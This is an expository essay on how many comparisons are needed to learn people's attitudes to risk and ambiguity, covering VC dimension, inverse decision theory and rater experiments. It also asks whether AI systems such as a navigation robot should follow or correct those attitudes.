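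### How flexible a theory is

The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on how many patterns of answers its theory can fit. If a theory could fit every possible set of answers to 50 questions, fitting the actual answers is no evidence that it will predict the 51st.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest k for which the theory can explain all 2^k patterns of answers to some list of k questions. For example, suppose a theory holds that a person carries an umbrella exactly when the chance of rain reaches some threshold. The theory can explain either answer to a single question. But no threshold fits someone who carries an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain and leaves it at home at 40%, and every other pair of questions also has a pattern the theory can't explain. So this theory has a VC dimension of 1.

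Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply this measure to choice under ambiguity. They rely on a known theorem that a theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some fixed number of comparisons is enough to predict new choices well, whoever the person is and however the questions arise, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. That number is of the order of

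(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of new choices the learner may get wrong and δ is the chance that it does worse. Basu and Echenique assume that people never make mistakes and that the learner already knows the utility of every outcome, so only the beliefs are unknown. Both assumptions make the learner's task easier than it is with real raters.

#### Expected utility

For expected utility, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states, which are the ways the uncertain facts could turn out. The upper bound comes from the independence axiom, which makes a choice between two bets depend only on the difference between their payoffs in each state. Each question is therefore equivalent to asking whether the person would accept that difference as a bet.

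With two states, say rain and no rain, each offer can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. If four points form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals, nobody can accept both ends of one diagonal and refuse both ends of the other, because the crossing point is a mixture of two accepted offers and also of two refused ones, so the person would have to both accept and refuse it. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, nobody can accept the corners and refuse the point inside. Radon's theorem extends the argument to any number of states. With n states, every list of n + 2 questions has an impossible pattern of answers, so the VC dimension is at most n + 1.

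Bets on single states show that it can't be much lower. Suppose there are ten states, and for each of nine of them we ask whether the person prefers a bet that pays 1 in that state to a sure 0.1. Each of the 512 possible patterns of answers fits some probability distribution, because the tenth state can have whatever probability is left over.

#### Choquet expected utility

Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with a capacity, which assigns a separate number to each event, and there are far more events than states. Basu and Echenique consider bets on every event that contains exactly half the states. With ten states, there are 252 such events. A capacity can't give an event a smaller number than it gives any event inside it, but none of these events contains another, so this rule doesn't restrict their numbers. A capacity can therefore give 1/2 to any selection of them and 1/3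 to the rest. If the questions ask whether the person prefers a bet paying 1 if the event occurs to a sure 0.4, every pattern of answers fits some capacity.

The VC dimension therefore grows exponentially, but it cannot exceed 2ⁿ + 1. The value of a bet is a weighted sum of the numbers assigned to the 2ⁿ events, so the geometric argument applies again, in a much larger space, to give this limit.

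#### Maxmin expected utility

A maxmin person accepts an offer only if its expected utility is at least zero under every distribution in their set. Each distribution can rule out some offers, and the set can contain any number of distributions. With three or more states, Basu and Echenique place the offers along a curve that bulges outwards, so that a straight cut can separate any one offer from the rest. Each cut corresponds to one distribution, so for any group of these offers, there is a set of distributions that makes the person refuse exactly that group. Since this works for any number of offers, the VC dimension is infinite.

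With two states, only the lowest and highest probabilities of rain matter. Each question divides the possible pairs of these probabilities with a line. Three lines create at most seven regions, so three questions can't produce all eight patterns of answers, and the VC dimension is 2. The same is true of Ellsberg's urn, despite its three colours, because people know the number of red balls and only the split between black and yellow is uncertain.

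The table applies the formula with ε and δ both set to 5%. The numbers of comparisons are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the formula leaves out a constant factor.

| Theory | VC dimension, 10 states | Comparisons | VC dimension, 20 states | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most 11 | 280 | at most 21 | 480 |
| Choquet | at least 252 | 5,100 | at least 184,756 | 3.7 million |
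| Maxmin | infinite | no finite number | infinite | no finite number |

Twenty states is not many. A medical answer that depends on ten separate yes-or-no facts involves 1,024 states, so even the expected-utility learner would need around 20,000 comparisons. An unrestricted Choquet learner would need more than anyone could collect.

### Restricting the set of beliefs

Basu and Echenique point out that the maxmin model becomes learnable if the set of distributions has a limited number of corners. If the set has at most five corners, for instance, the learner can't add a new distribution to explain each new refusal.

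Another way to restrict the model is to start from one distribution P and add a single number for doubt. Suppose a person trusts P with weight 1 − t and otherwise expects the worst:

V(f) = (1 − t) · (expected utility of f under P) + t · (lowest utility that f can give).

This is a special case of maxmin. The value is a weighted sum with one weight per state and one for doubt, so the VC dimension grows linearly in the number of states, as it does for expected utility. However, the model applies the same degree of doubt to every source of uncertainty, so it can't represent someone who trusts published trial results completely and distrusts only their own guesses.

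The Hurwicz criterion is simpler still and scores each option by a fixed weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Nunez and Schneider (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion*, show that it is learnable and give an efficient algorithm that either fits the criterion to the data or rejects it. But a model with few parameters isn't always learnable. Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

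Data can also be useful when the VC dimension is infinite. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study an estimator that picks, from a permitted class, the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices. They prove that it approaches the person's true preference as data accumulate, whatever the VC dimension. The person may make almost any kind of mistake, as long as they choose the option they prefer more than half the time. But the questions have to cover the whole range of options, and the permitted class must satisfy some technical conditions. A finite VC dimension also guarantees how fast the estimate converges. Without one, no number of comparisons fixed in advance is enough for every possible person.

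Recovering a preference does not always recover the utilities and beliefs behind it. Dividing someone's utilities by ever larger numbers never changes their choices, but the utilities approach zero, which would make all options equally good. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, avoid this by fixing the utilities of the lowest and highest amounts of money at 0 and 1. They also consider only preferences under which a bet that pays more in every state is at least as good. Under these conditions, error-free answers to a suitable series of questions eventually reveal the utility function and, for a maxmin person, the set of distributions.

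Estimating a rater's utility accurately may take many comparisons. For noisy choices between options that pay an amount in each of d states, one bound on the error in the estimated utility shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of comparisons. With three states, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many comparisons. Under Basu and Echenique's formula, halving the share of wrong predictions takes only about twice as many. Predicting more choices of the same kind is therefore much easier than learning what the rater values.

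An approximate estimate of a person's preferences can be enough to test whether they belong to a given class. In *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024) fit a preference to the data and calculate how far it could be from the true one. If the fitted preference is further than that from every member of the class, the true preference is almost certainly outside the class. One of their tests checks for betweenness, a weaker condition than independence, under which a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them.

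### Decisions that reveal a trade-off

The numbers so far are for the worst case over all possible questions, but some questions are much more informative than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show which ones for a simple but common kind of decision. In their example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who isn't having one or by failing to treat someone who is, and an observer wants to learn how the doctor weighs these two errors. This problem is called inverse decision theory.

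Let c be the loss from treating a patient who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an average loss of (1 − q) · c and not treating has an average loss of q · (1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat when q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can estimate c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

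The estimate is within ε of the true c if the observed patients include one just below the threshold and one just above it, each within ε. For this to happen with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions give c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number is about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

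If it is clear whether each patient is having a heart attack, all doctors make the same decisions regardless of c, their tradeoff between false alarms and missed heart attacks, so c can't be inferred from even a million decisions. Comparisons of finished answers have a similar limitation. If a rater ranks a false alarm above a missed heart attack, we still don't know how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

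The method also works for some doctors who don't make the best decision, such as a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer has to work this out, the number grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about four times as many decisions.

#### What a weighted threshold looks like

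Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how the probabilities are distributed and that the doctor minimises expected cost. They leave prospect theory to future work. Suppose instead that the doctor treats when the weighted probability of a heart attack reaches c. Under the curve that turns 1% into 7.9%, a doctor whose true c is 0.079 starts treating at a 1% chance, and the observer concludes that c is 0.01. The true value implies that missing a heart attack is about 12 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, while the observer's estimate implies that it is 99 times as bad.

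The error is in the opposite direction for a doctor who is reluctant to treat. A true c of 0.78 is estimated as 0.90, so missing a heart attack seems to matter less to this doctor than it does. Observing more decisions can't reveal the mistake, because any rising weighting curve fits them equally well with a suitable c.

To correct for the weighting, the observer needs decisions in which the possible losses are already known. For instance, the same doctor might pay up to $7.90 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100. If these amounts are small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to money, the doctor's weight for a 1% chance is 7.9%, and the observer can replace the estimate of 0.01 with 0.079. This assumes that the doctor weights a patient's risk in the same way as a financial one, which would need to be tested separately.

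### Predicting people from thirteen choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how much an AI system can learn about a person's attitude to risk from a few real choices. Their 267 online participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict these new choices from either the earlier choices or the written instructions. Participants' bonuses could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

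| Information used for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Choices on the two easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and written prompts was small but statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the results were similar with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude. Two choices were enough to match the prompts if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to produce Allais-type reversals. In the easy pairs, one option dominated the other or had a much higher average payoff. The agent predicted 99% of participants' choices on new easy pairs, but those choices revealed little about anyone's attitude to risk.

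Ellis and Huang also counted the common ratio and common consequence effects, standard or reverse, in each participant's first 13 choices. The maximum was four. A quarter of participants showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. Each additional effect lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when it used the written prompt and by 2.6 points when it used the choices. Between participants with no effects and those with all four, fitted accuracy falls from 77% to 61% with the prompt and from 78% to 68% with the choices.

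Ellis and Huang suggest, as one explanation, that a person who violates expected utility has more to communicate. An expected-utility maximiser has to describe only a utility function, while someone who follows prospect theory also has to describe how they weight probabilities. Few people could put their weighting curve into words, but it still affects their choices.

The prediction rates don't show that the agent had learned any such curve. The expected-utility model predicted as many choices correctly as the agent did, although three quarters of participants had made at least one pair of choices that no utility function can explain without error. Fitting cumulative prospect theory gave similar results. With 13 choices per person, a model that describes someone's preferences better may not predict their choices any better, because the learner has to estimate the extra parameters from very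 little data. The Allais-type questions are also of limited use, because only one in each set of three includes a gamble with two prizes, and the learner can't distinguish Ana from Ben using the other two.

Random error could explain part of the result. Someone who flips a coin for every choice shows two of the four effects on average and is impossible to predict, so the count of effects partly measures inconsistency. But if random error were the only cause, it should pull both accuracies towards 50% and narrow the gap between them. Instead, the gap widens from about 1 percentage point to 7. This favours Ellis and Huang's explanation, but not decisively, because a person who chooses carelessly may also write a careless prompt.

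## Whether a system should follow these attitudes or correct for them

Predicting people's choices and choosing on their behalf are different tasks. Suppose a developer has correctly fitted the navigation model from earlier sections, in which a collision is as bad as a 100-minute delay and a 1% chance of a collision gets a decision weight of 7.9%. The developer still has to decide whether the robot should use that weight when it picks a route.

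- Following: the system ranks options as the person would, using both the fitted utilities and the fitted attitude to uncertainty.
- Correcting: the system keeps the utilities, drops the attitude, and maximises average utility using the best available probabilities.
- Changing the question: the developer asks for judgements that don't depend on the rater's attitude to uncertainty, or teaches raters to answer as the learner assumes they do.

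### One detour under three policies

Suppose the direct route has a 1% risk of collision, and the safe detour takes 5 minutes longer on every trip. A robot that follows the person's attitude values the direct route at −7.9 and the detour at −5, so it takes the detour. A robot that corrects for the attitude values the direct route at −1 and takes it.

The developer could instead ask raters to compare 1,000 trips with exactly ten collisions to 1,000 trips that each take 5 minutes longer, so that neither option involves chance. Someone who counts every collision as 100 minutes should accept the collisions, because they count as 1,000 minutes in total and the detours add 5,000. The robot then takes the direct route, as it does when the developer corrects for the raters' attitudes, but the developer doesn't have to fit a weighting curve.

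A standard reward model trained on choices at a 1% risk would also favor the detour, but its collision penalty would be inflated, so it would match the person's choices only when the risk is near 1%.

A developer who wants a system to follow these attitudes must also decide what counts as one choice. If the curve applies to each trip separately, 1,000 direct trips count as a total loss of 7,900 minutes. If it applies to the combined outcome of all 1,000 trips, they count as a loss of only about 1,010 minutes, because the number of collisions is unlikely to be far above ten. A person with these attitudes would take the detour on a single trip but refuse to commit to taking it 1,000 times.

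This favours the direct route for a commuter who makes the trip for years. It doesn't settle which route is better for 1,000 passengers who make the trip once each, since each faces a single 1% risk and would choose the detour.

### The case for correcting: choices in stages

The main argument for correcting these attitudes is that people who violate the independence axiom can lose money through a series of trades, each of which they want to make. For example, a person might prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This person might start with a ticket that gives a 25% chance of 3,000.

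1. For a fee of 10, a trader offers to replace the ticket with a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble. This amounts to a 20% chance of 4,000, so the person accepts.
2. Three times in four, they don't get to play the gamble and have lost 10.
3. Otherwise, they now hold an 80% chance of 4,000. For another 10, the trader offers to replace it with a sure 3,000, and the person accepts again.

They end up with what the original ticket would have paid, minus 10 or 20. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The one in the background section exploited circular preferences, but this person's preferences are transitive at every stage. The trader profits because the person, unlike an expected-utility maximiser, ranks the same two options differently before and after the first draw.

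Someone who foresees the second trade can refuse the first. They pay no fees, but they keep the 25% chance of 3,000 when they would rather have the 20% chance of 4,000. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another response, resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute person buys the new ticket planning to play the gamble, and sticks to the plan if the first draw succeeds. They pay one fee and get the prospect they wanted.

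Critics reply that after the draw succeeds, the person would rather have the sure 3,000, and nothing that can still happen gives them a reason to refuse it. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that this reasoning is circular, because the critics assume that a risk no longer matters once it has passed, which someone who rejects the independence axiom need not accept.

Resolute choice is easier for a machine than for a person, because a developer can program the machine to keep to its plan. But the machine must then account for risks that never materialised. A reward that depends only on the current step leaves those risks out, which is one reason such rewards can't express most risk-sensitive objectives.

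The money pump is a serious objection to calling these preferences rational, but it is less useful for judging how much harm they do in practice, because it requires a trader who knows the person's preferences and offers the trades in the right order. For the commuter's robot, the greater harm is probably the 5,000 minutes it spends on detours to avoid ten collisions.

### The case for following: risk as a matter of taste

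In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, under which a person can violate independence and still be rational. For a gamble with two outcomes, its formula is

value = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a rising function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Mathematically this is rank-dependent utility, and Ben from the previous section, who squares every probability, is an example of someone who follows it.

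Buchak interprets the function differently from economists who see it as a distortion of the odds. On her interpretation, Ben knows that a coin lands heads half the time, but he cares more about what he is sure to get than about a chance of getting more. In her view, rationality requires people to pursue their goals effectively but leaves them free to decide how much a good average can make up for a bad worst case.

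Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities report. Both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. Suppose A is worth 10 to each of them, B is worth 4 and no dinner is worth 0. Nate's choice maximises the average, since trying A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 4. If Kate squares probabilities as Ben does, trying A is worth only 2.5 to her, less than B.

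A defender of expected utility could say that Kate must dislike the disappointment of being turned away, and that her utilities should include this. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this approach but don't favour it. Its drawback is that if utilities can depend on any feature of a gamble, no choice could violate the theory.

However, Buchak's argument doesn't automatically justify the detour. If the passenger squares the probability of arriving safely, a 1% risk of collision gets a weight of only about 2%, and they should take the direct route. The detour is justified only if they raise the probability to a power of at least 5.1. With a power of 5.1, they would also accept a 97-minute detour to avoid a 50% risk, more than twice their actual limit of 45 minutes.

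Buchak's formula allows a function r that reproduces the fitted curve exactly. But a developer who wants to follow that curve needs some reason to believe it reflects what the passenger cares about rather than the passenger's difficulty with small probabilities.

#### Missing information

Defences of ambiguity aversion are based on how much evidence a person has for a probability. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, a person has good grounds for a 50% belief in heads. If a coin is bent and nobody has tossed it, they may settle on 50% only because they have no evidence favouring either side. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that a rational belief needs some justification, and that a person whose evidence doesn't single out one probability need not act as if it did.

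Ambiguity aversion can also make people abandon their own plans when they choose in stages. Suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player wins automatically if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they are told so and then bet on red or black. In advance, a maxmin player plans to bet on black, because black or yellow wins with a known probability of 2/3. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they switch to red, because black could now have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and red any probability from 1/3 to 1. Unless they can commit to the original plan, they would pay not to receive the information.

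An AI system may also have better information than the rater did. Take the earlier maxmin rater, who treats a collision risk of 1% to 5% as if it were 5% and would accept a 5-minute detour to avoid it. Suppose the robot has enough data to estimate the risk at 3%. If it copies the rater's choice, it guards against uncertainty that its data have already resolved. Even a developer who respects ambiguity aversion could apply it to the robot's information instead of the rater's, which would limit the detour to 3 minutes. The rater's caution would then affect the robot's choices only where the robot's data also leave the odds uncertain.

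### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

If people would take back choices that violate independence, a system arguably serves them better by correcting for those choices than by following them. Pawitan and Lee report that economists including Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, all later Nobel laureates, made such choices when Allais presented his problem in 1952. Leonard Savage also made them, but changed his mind.

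Savage rewrote both questions as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each question, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option you choose. The remaining 11 offer the same choice in both questions. After seeing this, he thought his original answers were inconsistent, and he wrote that by reversing one of them he had "corrected an error".

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people react the same way. Their laboratory experiment had three main stages and 110 participants, most of them students at Ohio State University.

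1. Participants saw a series of decision rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was independence and another was its opposite, which reverses a preference whenever both options are mixed with a third.
2. They chose between lotteries that were likely to produce violations.
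3. They saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had picked. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what participants earned. In the first stage, 83% picked independence and 14% picked its opposite, so few people were accepting every rule. But 75% of those who picked independence later violated it at least once.

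Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people. The table shows what participants did when their choices broke a rule they had picked.

| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
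| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

When people's choices in the laboratory conflicted with a rule they had picked earlier, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%, across all six standard rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes. The evidence is weaker for independence, where people changed their choices only about a third of the time. Online, people were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend on reflection, so some of them may have been following a rule just because they had picked it.

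When their choices conflicted with the independence rule, online participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed the choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. We would expect the opposite if careful thought made independence more convincing, so these results are another reason for doubt.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) re-analysed the data one rule at a time. Only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives did people revise their choices to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that adding a third option should not change a choice between two. The paper's own experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the effect for this rule, with revision rates of 21% for the rule and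 7% for its opposite. The experiment did not test the independence axiom.

Bayle and colleagues also point to a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, and two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people still violated independence after reading Savage's argument. They suggest that people reject the axiom, but also that people may find it too complex to recognise when they have broken it.

If people understand independence and reject it, a system that corrects for their violations overrides their considered view. If they endorse it but can't see when they have broken it, correcting may give them what they want. The experiments don't rule out either explanation, and the laboratory comparison for independence is particularly weak because it includes only 29 violations of the opposite rule.

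The wording of the arguments may affect the results too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching". Practice alone avoids this and can bring choices closer to expected utility, but its effect on independence may be small. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of people who violated independence fell by only 4 percentage points by the fourth round of the same choices, a change that was not statistically significant. The share who contradicted themselves by reversing a choice between sets of lotteries fell by 22 points.

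Reflection doesn't clearly favour expected utility when the odds are unknown, either. Kuzmics and colleagues showed people explanatory videos, which reduced bets on the urn with known odds only among those who could also hedge with a coin.

#### The same patterns without risk

People may weight probabilities oddly because lotteries are hard to evaluate. Ryan Oprea tested this in 2024 by asking people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. The lottery pays the contents of one random box, while the mirror pays the average of all 100, which is $2.50 for certain.

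A mirror involves no risk, so a person's attitude to risk can't affect its value. Yet participants tended to overvalue mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalue those with many, much as they did with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from the difficulty of combining amounts and probabilities. On this view, the navigation robot should correct for the passenger's 7.9% weight, because it reflects an error in calculation.

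Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues disputed this in 2025. They found that about three quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who got every question right valued mirrors and lotteries differently, as we would expect if attitudes to risk mattered. Participants who misunderstood the mirrors may have treated them as lotteries. If so, their similar values for the two would not show that complexity explains both.

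More choices of the same kind won't show whether a fitted curve describes a preference or a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning people's biases and preferences together. It shows that without assumptions about which errors people make, even a rule that favours simple explanations can't rule out that people are trying to get what they like least. A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as whether people endorse the choices the curve predicts.

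### Changing what raters are asked

A developer who can get raters to answer the way a reward model assumes may not need to fit their attitudes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid and gains or loses points. Participants learned the scoring first, so the researchers knew what each move was worth. The participants then compared pairs of short paths.

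The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two models of preference. Under partial return, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under regret, they prefer the path with better decisions, measured by how far each move falls short of the best one available. For instance, one version of the question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, and another asked which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret. The control group said which path they preferred.

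The table shows whether each method made the labels fit the intended model significantly better than the control group's labels did.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to work it out | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them in one game, then collect labels in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
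| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | No |

These p-values don't measure the size of the effects, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as relatively small. The tests also compare individual labels, though each person supplied dozens. With nine or ten people per group, a different set of participants might respond quite differently.

Labels that fitted the assumed model more closely didn't always produce a better reward. Rewards learned from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group. In the same game, rewards learned from people trained to use partial return did so less often than the control group's, although these people's labels also fitted the assumed model better.

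In one follow-up experiment, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place on the grid. Neither reworded question significantly improved the fit to its intended model. A question meant to draw attention to expected future points significantly shifted people towards the regret model instead.

None of these experiments tested the independence axiom. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they did not address risk aversion or uncertainty, but they suggest that similar methods could work for models that include them. An experimenter could test this by training some raters with Savage's numbered tickets and then asking which detours they would accept at collision risks of 1%, 10% and 50%. If the training worked, the accepted detours should move towards the ratio 1:10:50, including at risks the training didn't cover.

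If raters learned to judge by regret, they would also learn to ignore how spread out the results are, because regret measures each decision by the average number of points it leads to. Their labels would then fit a standard reward model, but a passenger who has thought about rare collisions and minds them more than the average reflects would have no way to express that.

Changing the question works better when it adds information instead of suppressing it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a system can learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a bad decision. They propose collecting both kinds of label. A developer of the robot could similarly ask people how bad a collision is compared with a sure delay, and separately which risks they would accept.

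### Whose attitude to risk?

The right policy may also depend on the system's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of the relationship between an AI agent and its user. A proxy agent represents the user and should copy their attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool produces good outcomes for many users, and its developer should set its attitude to risk or allow only a narrow range of attitudes.

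Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a user's relationship with an AI system to relationships between people. A personal assistant works out with the client how to act on their behalf, while a lawyer must also meet the standards of a profession. If Kate asks an AI assistant to book dinner, it should probably choose the safer restaurant, B, because only her evening is at stake and she may well object to a gamble. An investment tool with thousands of customers might reasonably refuse to take risks that some of them would accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues also note that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal and reputational harm.

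A proxy agent needs good evidence of its own user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices well, and that different ways of measuring this attitude can give inconsistent results. An agent that copies a badly measured attitude may serve its user worse than one with a sensible default.

Trying to match attitudes without asking any users can go wrong, as *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) shows. The study used 400 fictional personas written by a language model. Two other models classified each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the researchers used such labels to train models to make statements that matched the persona.

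One of the two models, a Llama model, classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Earlier studies find that women are more risk-averse on average, but an assistant that followed this rule would treat a woman who likes taking risks as risk-averse. The labels also didn't match how the model chose between gambles when it was given these personas. Before the extra training, its choices implied a loss aversion of about 0.5 for both sexes, so losses counted half as much as gains, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people was 2.25.

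Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the more basic assumption that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences, corrected or not. They argue that expected utility theory isn't a sufficient standard of rationality because it requires only that preferences be consistent with each other, so someone with cruel goals can satisfy it perfectly. They also argue that it isn't a necessary standard, because a tool can have preferences that are coherent within its own task without having a utility function that covers everything.

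They propose that AI systems instead meet standards appropriate to their social roles, agreed on by the people the systems affect. This approach suits the navigation robot better than any of the three policies alone. A collision can injure a pedestrian as well as the passenger, and the passenger's choices are not evidence of what risks the pedestrian would accept. A standard for robot drivers could limit the risk to other people and let the passenger choose among the routes that meet the limit.

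The people negotiating the limit would still have to weigh rare injuries against frequent delays, and they would bring their own attitudes to risk. The organiser would also have to decide whether to ask them about a 1% chance of a collision on one trip or about ten collisions in a thousand trips.
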